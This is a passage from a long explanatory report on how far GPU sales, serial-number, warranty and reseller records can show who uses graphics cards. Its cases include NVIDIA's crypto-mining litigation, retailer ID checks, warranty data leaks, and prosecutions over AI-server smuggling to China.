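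The $199 million for the first quarter is about 17% of NVIDIA's gaming revenue in those months, although Fletcher at one point wrote "about half". The last column is the least reliable because it is the difference between two larger numbers. If Prysm's total for February to April 2018 were 10% too high, the gaming-card figure would drop from $75 million to about $42 million.

Some of Prysm's choices probably made its estimate too low. By comparing one peak with the next, it assumed that every card in use at the first peak was still mining at the second, so it missed new cards that replaced retired ones. Other choices could have made the estimate too high, since someone who started mining with a gaming card they already owned would raise the hashrate without buying anything. In August 2018, Huang told analysts that gamers could mine while they slept, so it was "kind of hard to say" why they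 had bought their cards.

Fletcher regarded the choice of the GTX 1060 as cautious because it was NVIDIA's cheapest and most economical model. That may be right for revenue, but it makes the estimated number of cards too high. Miners also liked faster models such as the GTX 1070 and 1080 Ti, and fewer of those would produce the same hashrate. If the average card was 30% faster than a GTX 1060, the estimate would fall from 16.9 million cards to 13 million. To count the cards, an analyst would need to know which models miners used, which the hashrate doesn't show.

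NVIDIA's share of mining cards was the most disputed number. The investors first assumed that it equalled the company's share of gaming cards, and the district judge objected that they had nothing to support this. They then substituted a mining estimate from Jon Peddie Research, and the revenue total stayed exactly the same. Sanchez complained that the Peddie figure came from a proprietary model that outsiders could not check, and that it covered only two quarters. By Fletcher's dating, those quarters ended in January 2017, before the boom. With a share of 60% instead of 69%, Prysm's figure for gaming cards falls from $1.13 billion to $0.90 billion, and it reaches zero only if the share is as low as 24%.

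The price is at least as doubtful. Fletcher described the 33% deduction as generous because retailers normally add less than 10%. But the retail price of a card also covers the board partner's costs and profit. If NVIDIA received half the retail price instead of two thirds, the gaming-card figure would be about $0.69 billion.

RBC Capital Markets, an investment bank with no connection to the plaintiffs, had published a similar result in January 2019. It estimated that NVIDIA earned $1.95 billion from mining between February 2017 and July 2018, or $1.35 billion more than the reported sales of the mining card. RBC assumed that NVIDIA had 75% of the mining market. Fewer details are available about RBC's method than about Prysm's, and Sanchez objected that the investors had not explained RBC's sources or its other assumptions.

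RBC's estimate covered eighteen months and Prysm's fifteen. Fletcher scaled RBC's $1.35 billion down to fifteen months, which gave $1.125 billion, and concluded that the two estimates matched almost exactly. But the mining card wasn't on sale in RBC's first three months, so all $602 million of its revenue belongs to the shorter period. Scaling RBC's full $1.95 billion to fifteen months and then subtracting the $602 million leaves $1.02 billion. If miners bought less than average in those first three months, as seems likely, the figure would be between $1.02 billion and $1.35 billion. Prysm's estimate is within that range, so the two broadly agree.

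Sanchez called Prysm's work "a series of educated guesses", made without internal documents or interviews with NVIDIA staff. This is fair, and it was a serious objection to a fraud claim, which depends on what executives knew. The objection matters less for estimating how many cards went into mining. Even with less favourable assumptions, the method suggests that miners bought several hundred million dollars' worth of gaming cards, far more than small miners buying a few each would explain.

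### What the regulator and the courts settled

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also brought a case over the same boom, which NVIDIA agreed to settle for $5.5 million in May 2022. The SEC found that in two quarters of fiscal 2018 the company had failed to disclose that mining was a significant part of its growth in gaming revenue, although it had information showing this. NVIDIA neither admitted nor denied the findings. They are the closest thing to an official answer on what NVIDIA knew, but they cover only the overall effect of mining and don't identify the buyers.

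The Supreme Court agreed in 2024 to hear NVIDIA's appeal in the investors' case, but dismissed it that December without deciding the legal questions. By then the investors could demand internal documents, and some of these appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Exclude and Granting Motion for Class Certification* (2026). The order, filed on 25 March, allowed the investors to sue on behalf of everyone who bought NVIDIA shares between 10 August 2017 and 15 November 2018.

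The judge cited NVIDIA's internal estimates of how much GeForce revenue came from miners, so the company had such figures, whatever their quality. The public version of the order blacks them out, but the investors' expert said they were substantially higher than the average estimate by outside analysts.

The documents also supported NVIDIA on one point. Kress had said in May 2018 that the mining card met most of the demand from miners in the previous quarter, and the District Court found this to be true. In Prysm's table, the mining card likewise accounts for $289 million of the $364 million total. The judge also accepted that the vast majority of gaming cards that quarter went to people who weren't mining. These findings apply only to the decision on class certification.

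Analysts' estimates of mining's share of gaming revenue in the same three months had varied widely. One put it as high as 20.7%, while Prysm's figure works out at about 4%. The hashrate was public, but analysts still had to decide how many of the new cards were NVIDIA's and how many of those were mining cards. An estimate for a whole boom can therefore be useful even when the figures for single quarters are not.

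No jury had heard the former employees or examined the database when the judge certified the class in March 2026, so the employees' most striking claims remain allegations. NVIDIA probably knew roughly how large mining was and could identify some of the biggest buyers. There is no good evidence that it could tell whether a miner or a gamer had bought each gaming card.

### Does AI training leave a comparable trace?

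Outsiders could use the hashrate to estimate the total amount of mining, but not to identify the miners. Each new block shows the digital address that received the reward, which often belonged to a pool, a service that combines the work of many miners and shares out the tokens. The block doesn't show a street address, a card's serial number or the shop that sold the card.

The sales side could identify some buyers, mostly those who bought in bulk. The account manager in China described orders of 50,000 or 100,000 cards at a time. The product director said groups of miners came to NVIDIA's headquarters about twice a month to ask for cheap gaming cards, and NVIDIA referred them to a distributor. A former employee in Moscow recalled a shop that sold 2,000 cards to one customer. An investigator could follow up any of these accounts through invoices, but would learn nothing about someone who bought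 a few cards at a time from several shops.

AI training leaves much less for an outsider to measure. Miners have to prove their work to the network to get paid, but a company can train a model on its own machines without telling anyone. If it later publishes the model, outsiders can sometimes estimate how much arithmetic the training took. A common rule of thumb is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it was trained on). A model with 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens would have needed about 48 billion trillion operations.

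A card that sustains 100 trillion operations per second would need about 5,600 days to do this work. The company could have used 56 cards for 100 days or 560 cards for 10 days. The published model would look the same either way, and it doesn't show where the cards were. Outsiders can't make even this rough estimate for a model that a company keeps for its own use.

Electricity use is another possible way to tell what GPUs are used for, but a weak one at small sites. A workstation with four high-end gaming cards draws a little over two kilowatts, about as much as an electric heater, and would draw a similar amount if a film studio used it for rendering. Sales of NVIDIA's mining card measured mining because the card had only one practical use. Workstation cards can train models, but engineers and animators buy them too, so sales of these cards don't measure training.

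Analysts of the mining boom could also compare their estimates with the public price of Ether, since miners bought cards when it rose and stopped when it fell. The unsold stock in late 2018 showed how much of the earlier demand had come from miners. Demand for AI training does not follow any public price as closely.

A few projects train a single model on computers that volunteers or paid participants connect over the internet, and some of these projects publish a log of who contributed. An outsider could use such a log to estimate the project's computing power, much as Prysm used the hashrate. But these logs cover only people who chose to join an open project, and a group that wanted to hide its training would not publish one.

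## Shops and warranty desks: purchase limits, serial numbers and returned cards

Shops have little reason to ask who is buying a graphics card until cards run short and resellers try to buy up each delivery. The RTX 5090, NVIDIA's fastest gaming card, and the RTX 5080, officially about half the price, went on sale on 30 January 2025 in tiny quantities. TechSpot reported that some shops got fewer than ten. Supplies ran short again the following winter. Many shops responded by limiting each customer to one card, so they had to decide how to recognise a customer who came back for a second.

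### One card per customer

Micro Center, an American chain of computer shops, sold the new cards only in person. Its *RTX 5090 & 5080 Launch FAQs* (2025) limited each customer to one card on launch day. An earlier answer in *5080 and 5090*, a thread on the chain's forum, had described the usual rule as one card per household, with a 30-day wait before the next. A customer asked how the shop would tell buyers apart, since a married couple at one address might each want a card.

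A shop can enforce a household limit only if it knows where buyers live. During the 2021 shortage, a Micro Center in Brooklyn turned away a foreign student who offered a passport, because the shop wanted an address as well as proof of identity. The chain's staff confirmed on the forum that buyers needed a state-issued driving licence or identity card, but a reply to steelaw in *acceptable ID for purchase of gpu* allowed any photo ID with a current home address.

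Online shops have more information for identifying buyers. The American retailer Newegg sells scarce products through a draw called the Shuffle, which requires an account and lets each customer win only once per event. Newegg blocks people it catches using several accounts, and it can ban the IP address of anyone who uses automated tools. It doesn't explain how it detects duplicate accounts, but Newegg's *Privacy Policy* lists delivery and billing addresses, telephone numbers and bank card numbers among the data it collects, and any of these could link two accounts. A win doesn't reduce a customer's chances in the next draw, so a customer could collect several cards over a year, and Newegg would have all of those purchases recorded under one account.

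NVIDIA went further with Verified Priority Access, a scheme for selling cards directly to gamers. According to Dataconomy (2025), applicants needed an NVIDIA account created by the morning of the launch, and NVIDIA checked their region, PC configuration, games and app use. Those it chose could buy one card each. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia brings back scalper-beating Verified Priority Access program* reported that the scheme was open only to customers in the United States and that the cards cost $1,999 or $999. In an earlier round, described in NVIDIA's *Continuing The Verified Priority Access Trial Program*, applicants had to sign up with the account they used for GeForce Experience, the program that reports usage data to NVIDIA. NVIDIA could link these buyers' names and delivery addresses to particular PCs, which it can't do for cards that board partners sell through distributors. But the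 scheme covered a limited number of cards, and only people who had already shared data with NVIDIA could qualify.

Buyers on NVIDIA's own site also promise that a card is for their personal or business use and not for resale. NVIDIA's *Terms of Sale* (2025) forbid them from using a virtual private network to hide their location. The terms let NVIDIA monitor where orders come from but don't require it to.

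Some Japanese shops tried to keep their cards in the country by refusing tax-free sales and then limiting the RTX 5090 and 5080 to residents, according to TechRadar's *Here's one of the strangest ways gamers are trying to buy*. Refusing tax-free sales may have made the records worse. To sell tax-free, a Japanese shop has to check the tourist's passport and send the tax authority an electronic record of the purchase, and neither happens when a tourist pays the full price in cash. One shop did not say how it would enforce its domestic-use rule, and staff were unlikely to ask for proof of residence, according to PC Gamer. A resident could also buy a card for a tourist. By December 2025, shops in Akihabara, Tokyo's electronics district, were allowing one card of each model per group of customers, as Tom's Hardware's *GPU crisis hits Japan* reported. Staff can apply that rule without keeping records,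 by looking at who is standing together.

These limits also apply only within one shop or chain. Someone who wants eight cards for a small server could buy two from each of four sellers, and no seller would see more than two. When there is no limit, a cash buyer needn't leave a name.

In a marketplace sale, an outside trader sells through a large shop's website. The shop has the buyer's account and usually the delivery address, but only the trader knows where the card came from. Some buyers resell their order before the card arrives, so the name on the order may belong to someone who never had the card. Newegg asks customers to report listings that show a Newegg order confirmation.

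### A declaration at the till

In early October 2026, at least one Micro Center shop began keeping much more detailed records. A customer who bought a PC containing an RTX 5090 in Tustin, California, posted a photo of a form that the manager had required. The form asked for the buyer's full name, address, photo ID, telephone number and email address. It also asked who would use the card, where they would install it and what for, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *Loja nos EUA obriga cliente a assinar termo*. Staff also scanned the buyer's driving licence, according to TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form*.

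A Micro Center shop required the buyer of a gaming PC to complete an end-use statement giving the place of use and the purpose, which shop sales records normally omit. The buyer also had to promise that the machine would never leave the United States. TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026) reports that the form follows federal guidance on preventing diversion but doesn't appear to be a legal requirement. The shop's manager said the process was two days old. Other customers said on Reddit that sellers had asked them for similar declarations, in some cases the year before. Micro Center had not answered questions from the press, so it isn't clear how many of its shops use the form.

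The form has no space for a serial number, but the manager told the customer that the hardware could be traced by serial number, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Exporttilalom* (2026). That could still be true because the PC was a PowerSpec, Micro Center's own brand. The company may have a build record linking the machine to the card inside it, and a receipt linking the machine to the buyer.

If a customs officer found the card abroad and read its serial number, Micro Center would have to trace the card to the machine, the machine to the receipt, and the receipt to the form. If the till had recorded only the product code, Micro Center could only list everyone who had bought that model.

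The declaration also records only what the buyer intended when filling it in. TechSpot asked what would happen if the owner sold the PC years later and the next owner exported it, or if someone stole it. The form at least gives investigators someone to question. Two anonymous commenters said Micro Center had refused to sell them an RTX 5090 because they had bought one before. If they are right, the chain keeps purchase histories for a long time and checks them at the till, but their comments are the only evidence.

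### Where a serial number goes

Board partners typically pack their boxed, serial-numbered cards into cartons and the cartons onto pallets, each with its own barcode. When the warehouse loads an order, scanning the pallet links every serial number on it to a customer and a date, provided the packing file is correct. The distributor then breaks up the pallet. Unless its staff scan each box as it goes out, the records show which distributor received a card but not which shop.

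The product barcode scanned at the till is the same on every box of a given model, and it is all the shop needs to set the price and adjust its stock. Recording the serial number takes a second scan. Shops have reasons to do this for expensive goods, since it stops a customer from returning an old, broken card in a new card's box and lets the shop tie an insurance plan to one item. In skabalino's *MAJOR RED FLAG!!! Microcenter sold us a 3090 graphics card*, a Micro Center customer complained that the Tustin branch refused to honour a protection plan because the card had no serial number on it. The chain also accepts used cards in part exchange only if it sold them, so it must have some way of checking its past sales, by serial number or by customer.

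Board partners ship cards to distributors by the pallet, but registration can show them who owns a particular card. The owner enters the serial number, the date and place of purchase, and contact details on the board partner's website. This takes effort, so owners mostly register when they get something in return.

Warranty terms determine which owners have a reason to contact the card's maker. They vary by country, model and board partner. Asus starts the warranty on the date of purchase or, if the owner has no receipt, on the date of manufacture in its records. It generally limits cover for graphics cards to the region of sale. EVGA, which left the graphics card business in 2022, let second owners claim under its standard warranty wherever they lived. In the United States, Zotac covers only the original purchaser, requires proof of purchase, and gives a third year of cover to buyers who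 register within 30 days.

EVGA's records could therefore identify a card's second owner. A second owner of a Zotac card has no reason to contact the company, or has a reason to pose as the first owner. Regional warranty limits have a similar effect on exported cards, because an owner who can't claim from another region won't contact the board partner when the card fails.

A faded serial number can also make it hard to match a card to its sales records. In September 2026, an RTX 5090 owner said NVIDIA had rejected a warranty claim for this reason, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia rejects RTX 5090 warranty claim because the card's serial number faded*. The card was a Founders Edition, which NVIDIA sells under its own name, and the number was printed on the metal bracket. The owner still had the box, invoice and order record, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技's *离谱！RTX 5090显卡序列号褪色遭拒保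 英伟达售后引发争议* (2026). Other owners then checked their cards and found the same fading. NVIDIA had not commented publicly. If the account is accurate, the owner's sales documents were not enough to convince NVIDIA that it had sold the card.

### What a return file holds

When a card fails, the owner asks the shop or the board partner for a return merchandise authorization (RMA), which creates a record of the fault, the card and the customer. Board partners don't publish these records, but in 2024 two of them exposed some by mistake.

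Zotac had put documents from its American branch on a server that Google could search. The video channel Gamers Nexus found them after a viewer searched for their own name. Tom's Hardware's *Zotac server misconfig exposed customer info to Google searches* reported that the return documents included full names, telephone numbers, email addresses and postal addresses. According to heise online's *Zotac breakdown*, customers had also uploaded invoices with their claims, and an invoice normally shows which shop sold the card and when. Digital Trends reported more than 20,000 entries, a figure no other outlet gave, and said they contained serial numbers and detailed return histories.

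A return record helps locate a card because it shows who had the card a year or two after the sale and where they wanted the replacement sent, while the sales record shows where the card went when it was new. The replacement usually has a different serial number, so the original sales record is then for a card the customer no longer has. The board partner may repair that card and send it to someone else. Only the return record is likely to have both serial numbers.

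According to landian.news, the exposed files also included invoices involving Micro Center and iBuyPower, an American system integrator. Zotac therefore kept some trade sales records on the same server as its customers' returns. Someone with lawful access might be able to match the invoices to the returns and follow a card from a wholesale order to a home address, but only if the invoices listed serial numbers.

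The same summer, the board partner MSI exposed return records containing 250,000 different email addresses, along with names, phone numbers, postal addresses and warranty claims, according to Have I Been Pwned's *MSI Data Breach*. MSI also makes laptops and motherboards, so many of these people had probably returned something else. Even if every address belonged to a graphics card owner, 250,000 is less than 1% of the roughly 34.5 million cards that all manufacturers shipped in 2024.

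MSI said state laws did not require it to notify anyone, because the files contained no social security or driving licence numbers. Micro Center scanned driving licences, so it could not have used that defence if its scans had leaked. A shop that collects enough data to identify its buyers reliably also faces more serious consequences if that data leaks.

### Boxes without cards

In the spring of 2025, a customer at Micro Center's new shop in Santa Clara, California, paid for a Zotac RTX 5090 and found three small backpacks in the box instead. Staff checked their stock and found 31 more tampered boxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dude, where's my GPU?*. At the $2,900 price that TechPowerUp (2025) gave for the card, the 32 missing cards were worth $92,800. Micro Center later said someone had altered the boxes at Zotac's factory in China, according to Wccftech's *User Receives A Bunch Of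 Backpacks Inside GeForce RTX 5090 Box*, which cited VideoCardz.

Serial and batch records are the natural way to test an explanation like this. The shop lists the numbers on the 32 boxes, and the board partner looks up the carton, pallet and packing date of each. If the boxes came from many pallets and shared only the shop's stockroom, a thief in the shop is the most likely explanation. If they all came from one pallet, the theft probably happened before staff unpacked it, either at the factory or on the way. Weights recorded at each stage could further narrow down where it happened, unless the thief matched the weight of the card. The same search shows where the rest of the batch went. PC Gamer suggested at the time that other shops might have affected boxes.

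All the paperwork would have looked correct until someone opened a box. According to the paperwork, the factory had shipped 32 cards, the shop had received them, and a customer had bought one. The real cards were somewhere else, though the records placed their serial numbers in Santa Clara. Zotac could flag those numbers and wait for a warranty claim, but it would learn nothing about a card that kept working or whose owner knew not to make a claim.

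### Who appears in the warranty files

A board partner's customer files mostly cover people who registered a card or sent one back. A simple calculation shows how large that group might be. Let r be the share of cards that owners register, f the share that fail each year and t the length of the warranty in years. If failures are unrelated to registration, and every card that fails under warranty goes back to the board partner, then:

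share of cards on file = r + (1 − r) × [1 − (1 − f)^t]

In an invented example, if owners register 20% of cards, 2% of cards fail each year and the warranty lasts three years, about 5.9% of cards fail within the warranty. The board partner would then have an owner's name on file for 24.7% of cards, or 24,700 in a batch of 100,000. Because registration contributes most of that share, doubling the failure rate to 4% would raise it only to about 29%, while halving registration would cut it to about 15%.

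Returns alone are much more likely to reveal large sites than small ones, because a site with more cards is more likely to have at least one fail. The table uses the same 2% failure rate over three years.

| Cards at the site | Chance that at least one goes back | Average number that go back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.06 |
| 4 | 22% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 45% | 0.6 |
| 50 | 95% | 2.9 |

A company with 50 cards would almost certainly appear in the return files, but it would look like a customer with about three. An analyst who knew the failure rate could divide the number of returned cards by 5.9% to estimate how many the company has, but chance would make the estimate very rough. About nine times in ten, a company with 50 cards would return between one and six, giving an estimate anywhere from 17 to 102. An office with four cards would usually not appear at all.

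Returns can also overstate heavy use, because cards that run day and night in a warm cupboard probably fail more often than cards used for gaming in the evening. If 5% of a batch is in heavy use and fails at 6% a year, while the rest fails at 2%, the heavily used cards would make up about 14% of returns, more than double their real share. Returns can understate heavy use too, because an owner who has broken an export rule or lost the receipt may buy a new card rather than file a claim.

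Some returns never reach the board partner, because a shop often swaps a card that fails in the first few weeks, and a system integrator may handle the claim for a PC it built. A warranty can also expire before the card is used. Tom's Hardware's *$5,245 prebuilt RTX 5090 PC's connectors melt after sitting boxed* describes a machine whose owner left it in its box for a year. Based on the sales record, the card would have appeared to be in use for that year. The PC builder, Digital Storm, and the card's maker, PNY, both rejected warranty claims, citing expired cover among other reasons.

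### A chip on another board

A graphics card's serial number identifies the board, which may no longer carry its GPU. 3dtested's *Scam RTX 5090 bought for $2,000 missing entire GPU chip* describes a repair technician who opened a Zotac card and found that someone had removed the GPU and all the memory but left the rest of the board intact. In a second case, a customer reported that a supposedly new MSI card from Amazon's French site was missing the same parts. According to 3dtested, thieves had probably intercepted the card before it reached Amazon's warehouse, where staff would have had almost no way to notice.

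The stolen parts are valuable because a skilled workshop can solder them to a different board. Workshops in China have done this with the older RTX 4090, doubling its memory and fitting a slimmer cooler that suits a server. The rebuilt card works but doesn't appear in any board partner's records. The empty board still has a valid serial number and perhaps a registered owner, so a count of serial numbers would include it and miss the working card.

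Each GPU chip has its own unique code, which NVIDIA's monitoring software can read. According to the software's manual, this code doesn't match any label on the board. Shops and distributors could read it only by installing the card in a computer and switching it on, so their sales records don't contain it. Rebuilding probably affects a small share of all cards, because it takes skill and is profitable only for the most expensive models, which are also the ones that export controls cover. Thieves and smugglers can also use false identifiers to disguise whole servers without touching the chips.

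### How far a trace gets

Serial numbers are most useful to an investigator who already has the card. Soon after the RTX 5090 launch, TechPowerUp reported that Zotac cards apparently meant for South Korea were on sale in China, where NVIDIA was allowed to sell only a weaker version. Later, a photo on Reddit appeared to show hundreds of MSI's unrestricted RTX 5090 cards on pallets in China. TweakTown's *MSI denies involvement after a shipment of its GeForce RTX 5090 GPUs* reported that MSI denied any involvement. With a few legible serial numbers from the boxes, MSI could probably have identified the distributor that bought the cards. The distributor would then have had to identify the next buyer.

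Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that investigates the supply of weapons, has done this kind of tracing for years. Its staff photograph the markings on weapons and components recovered from war zones. They ask the manufacturer who bought the item, then ask that buyer the same question, and so on. Companies reply voluntarily, and the trace ends when someone has no record or doesn't answer.

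*Tracing the Supply of Components Used in Islamic State IEDs* (2016) examined more than 700 components of homemade bombs, including mobile phones, electronic parts, wires and chemicals. It identified 51 companies in 20 countries that had made, sold or received them. In the cases it could reconstruct, manufacturers had lawfully sold the goods to distributors in the region, who resold them to small traders, which the report called the weakest link in the chain. The records identified the manufacturer and often the importer, but they became scarce at about the point where Islamic State's buyers got involved.

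Markings can be informative even when nobody replies. In early 2024, the organisation examined the wreckage of a North Korean missile that had hit the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv and documented more than 290 foreign electronic components. It concluded from the manufacturing dates marked on them that the missile was assembled no earlier than March 2023. A date code gives the earliest possible date of a transfer, but thousands of identical parts can share the same code, so the manufacturer may not be able to use it to identify which customer bought a particular part.

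A graphics card is easier to trace at first, because it has a unique serial number and its board partner is a large company that keeps shipping records. The board partner should be able to name the distributor it shipped the card to. If the distributor scans its boxes, it should be able to name the shop or small trader that bought the card. A trader who sold the card for cash may be able to give only a date and a price.

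## Workstation builders, server makers and resellers: customer files tested in court

A company that sells servers often deals with a business customer for years, so it learns far more about that customer than a shop learns about someone buying a gaming card. Its customer file can name the server's user, the room it is in and the cards inside it. In 2025 and 2026, US prosecutors charged several people, including a co-founder of a large server maker, with putting false information into such files. The court papers let readers compare what some sellers had on file with where prosecutors say the hardware went.

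### What builds up in the file

A university laboratory in Sheffield might ask a reseller for three workstations with four GPUs each. The reseller would send a quote and then register the deal with the manufacturer, naming the end customer, the products and the expected order date. If the manufacturer accepts the registration, it gives that reseller a better price than it gives rivals who bid later for the same job. Dell, HPE and Lenovo all run deal registration schemes. If the laboratory places the order, the customer file keeps growing for as long as the machines are under contract.

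The table shows what each document usually adds. Like the earlier comparison of sellers, it reflects common practice and not a survey.

| Document | What it usually adds | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Quote | Models, quantities, a contact person | The customer may buy fewer machines, or none |
| Deal registration | End customer's name and town | The reseller writes it before the sale |
| Configuration | Model and number of cards in each machine | The owner can add or remove cards later |
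| Order and invoice | Who pays, final quantity | The payer may be a head office or a leasing company |
| Delivery note | Address, often the machines' serial numbers | The goods may go to an installer's workshop |
| Support contract | Site address, local contact, serial numbers | The owner may move a machine without telling anyone |
| Service visit | Proof that a machine was at an address on a given day | Covers mostly machines that break down |

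An analyst has to know which stage of a sale a document comes from. If three resellers each quote for the laboratory's 12 cards, adding up the quotes gives 36 cards.

### Why manufacturers pay for names

Through deal registration, a manufacturer gives resellers a discount for naming end customers it doesn't sell to directly. The manufacturer learns about demand months before the order and can avoid offering the same customer several different special prices.

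Manufacturers pay some discounts only after the sale, like the refund on cards for a school in the earlier example. Before paying, the manufacturer usually wants the customer's name and an invoice, and it may ask for serial numbers so that nobody can claim twice for one machine.

Manufacturers also need customers' names to work out sales credit, the share of a sale that counts towards a salesperson's targets and commission. If a distributor in London buys the machines and the laboratory that will use them is in Sheffield, two sales teams may want the credit, so both have a reason to press the reseller for the customer's name.

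These payments do little to improve the records of small orders, because few resellers would register a deal for a single card. They can also encourage false entries. A reseller that gets a special price for universities can profit by naming a university as the customer and selling the machines to someone else. A salesperson close to a sales target has little reason to question a large order.

### Where the line breaks

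The user's name reaches the manufacturer only if every seller in between passes it on. If a distributor and two resellers each do so independently in 80% of sales, the manufacturer gets the name in about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Real sellers aren't independent, because the name tends to be passed all the way up in a registered deal and lost at the first step in a sale from stock.

A support contract can fill this gap in the records, because if the laboratory registers its workstations for on-site repair, the manufacturer gets the address directly, whatever the resellers did. A customer that buys no contract and repairs its own machines may still appear only as a reseller's sale to "another trader".

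### An order that fell through

The most detailed public account of a seller's file concerns a sale that never went ahead. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to buy servers from a California company and send them to China through Thailand. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023 on behalf of a Thai company. The order included 600 servers with chips that needed a licence for export to China. English signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 paid more than $20 million towards the order.

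The seller then had a named buyer, a signed end-use statement and a large deposit. The first recorded doubts arose when English asked the seller to copy Zheng and Kelly on a discussion of its compliance review. The seller replied that Zheng's company was based in China, and that it was "odd" to see nobody from the Thai company among the recipients. In February the chip maker tried and failed to verify the Thai end user, and the deal collapsed. English allegedly tried again in April with a second Thai company and 500 servers, and that deal collapsed too.

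Investigators later obtained the defendants' text messages. In one exchange, Kelly told English that "they" needed more details about his company, its customers and its revenue, and English answered that he had faked them weeks earlier. The seller had evidently asked sensible questions, but it put them to the people whose honesty it needed to check.

NVIDIA and the server maker Supermicro alerted law enforcement, according to the complaint as reported by The Daily Signal. NVIDIA told the trade magazine CRN that the case showed its due diligence worked well (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). That is a fair claim about these two orders, but the case doesn't show how many false orders got through, because successful ones would look like ordinary sales.

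### EarthMade: the right goods and the wrong user

Federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer, a reseller in City of Industry, California, on 1 October 2026. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) lists the charges as conspiracy to break export law, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. Prosecutors say he bought servers in 2023 and 2024 and sent them to China through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

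The manufacturers knew EarthMade as a business that sells to others. In *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, Kovar (2026) found a wide range of Supermicro servers, one Dell server and several NVIDIA products on EarthMade's website, though the Justice Department has not said who made the servers in the case. A manufacturer's file on a reseller also needs to name the company it is buying for. Prosecutors allege that Lui and others supplied false documents for this part of the file, naming users and destinations that needed no licence.

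A false customer file can contain accurate details. *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026) reports that in January 2024 Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. The packing list showed that they contained GPUs that could not go to China without a licence. The servers then travelled from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. According to prosecutors, the papers gave the correct product, quantity and first destination, but allegedly gave false information about who would ultimately use the servers and where.

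A March 2024 email helped to expose the difference. In it, an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian official that the 27 servers had gone on to a buyer in China. Prokerala's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026) reports that, from January to October 2024, two shipping companies based in Malaysia also paid EarthMade over $176 million. Shipping companies normally charge for moving goods and don't pay the seller for them. Payments of this size would stand out in EarthMade's bank records, but the manufacturers would have seen only EarthMade's own payments to them.

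This order of 27 servers makes up roughly 2.5% of the alleged $300 million, which would buy about 1,070 servers at the same price. Prosecutors have not yet proved any of the allegations at trial.

### Janford: a property company with no property deals

The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, as a front that never took part in a property transaction. According to the indictment, its owners and two other men used it to buy NVIDIA GPUs and export them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. They allegedly exported 400 A100s, an older data-centre GPU, in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, which contained ten HPE supercomputers with H100 GPUs and 50 separate H200s.

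One of the four defendants, Brian Raymond, founded Bitworks, an Alabama reseller. Tom's Hardware reported that Bitworks acquired the hardware legally and then sold it to Janford. Bitworks' suppliers could therefore have accurately recorded a sale to an American reseller, and Bitworks a sale to Janford, an American company in Tampa. The hardware went abroad only in the next step, which prosecutors say the group hid with false paperwork and fake contracts. According to Fortune (2025), the group also placed orders through a second American company and bought from more than one vendor, so a single vendor's file might not have shown the full quantity.

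Any seller could have checked the company's name, which suggested a property business. Property firms seldom need data-centre GPUs, although some companies change their business and keep an old name. Prosecutors also point to more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. That is about $9,700 for each of the 400 A100s. The transfers connect the group to Chinese money, but alone they don't show which GPUs it paid for or identify a user.

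The Janford account comes from an indictment, but Alan Hao Hsu, who ran a company called Hao Global near Houston, pleaded guilty to smuggling in a similar case centred on H100 and H200 GPUs (Click2Houston, 2025). The US Department of Justice said authorities had seized more than $50 million in NVIDIA products and cash in the wider investigation. It had also charged two other businessmen, but Hsu's plea does not prove their alleged involvement.

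### Supermicro: a count of 2,107 servers

The largest case involves Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The company is not a defendant.

Supermicro's customer file listed a Southeast Asian company as the buyer and end user of about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants and the buyer's executives prepared false documents to support that entry and sent large quantities of the servers on to China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

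Supermicro's compliance staff looked beyond the customer file and began an audit in late 2024, according to Fortune (2026). They also held back shipments as the buyer's orders grew, but Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted and weaken the review, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). In August 2025 the compliance team counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say these were non-working imitations and that the real servers had already left for China.

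The count probably covered only part of the purchases. At EarthMade's price of about $280,000, $2.5 billion would buy roughly 8,900 servers, and at twice that price about 4,400. Even if the warehouse had matched the file perfectly, most of the buyer's servers would have gone unexamined, unless they cost much more than that.

Counting also confirms only that 2,107 objects look like servers. An auditor has to switch a machine on to learn whether it is one, but this needn't take long because a small random sample is enough. If half the machines are imitations, five chosen at random will include at least one about 97% of the time. If only a tenth are, the auditor needs 22 machines for a 90% chance of finding one. Choosing at random is harder when the buyer controls the building and, as prosecutors allege here, one of the seller's managers is helping the buyer.

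The evidence against the defendants came from outside the customer file. Prosecutors cite encrypted messages about quantities, delivery locations in China and ways to mislead the compliance team. They also have surveillance recordings of Sun and others preparing imitation servers with false identifiers for a US government inspection in December 2025.

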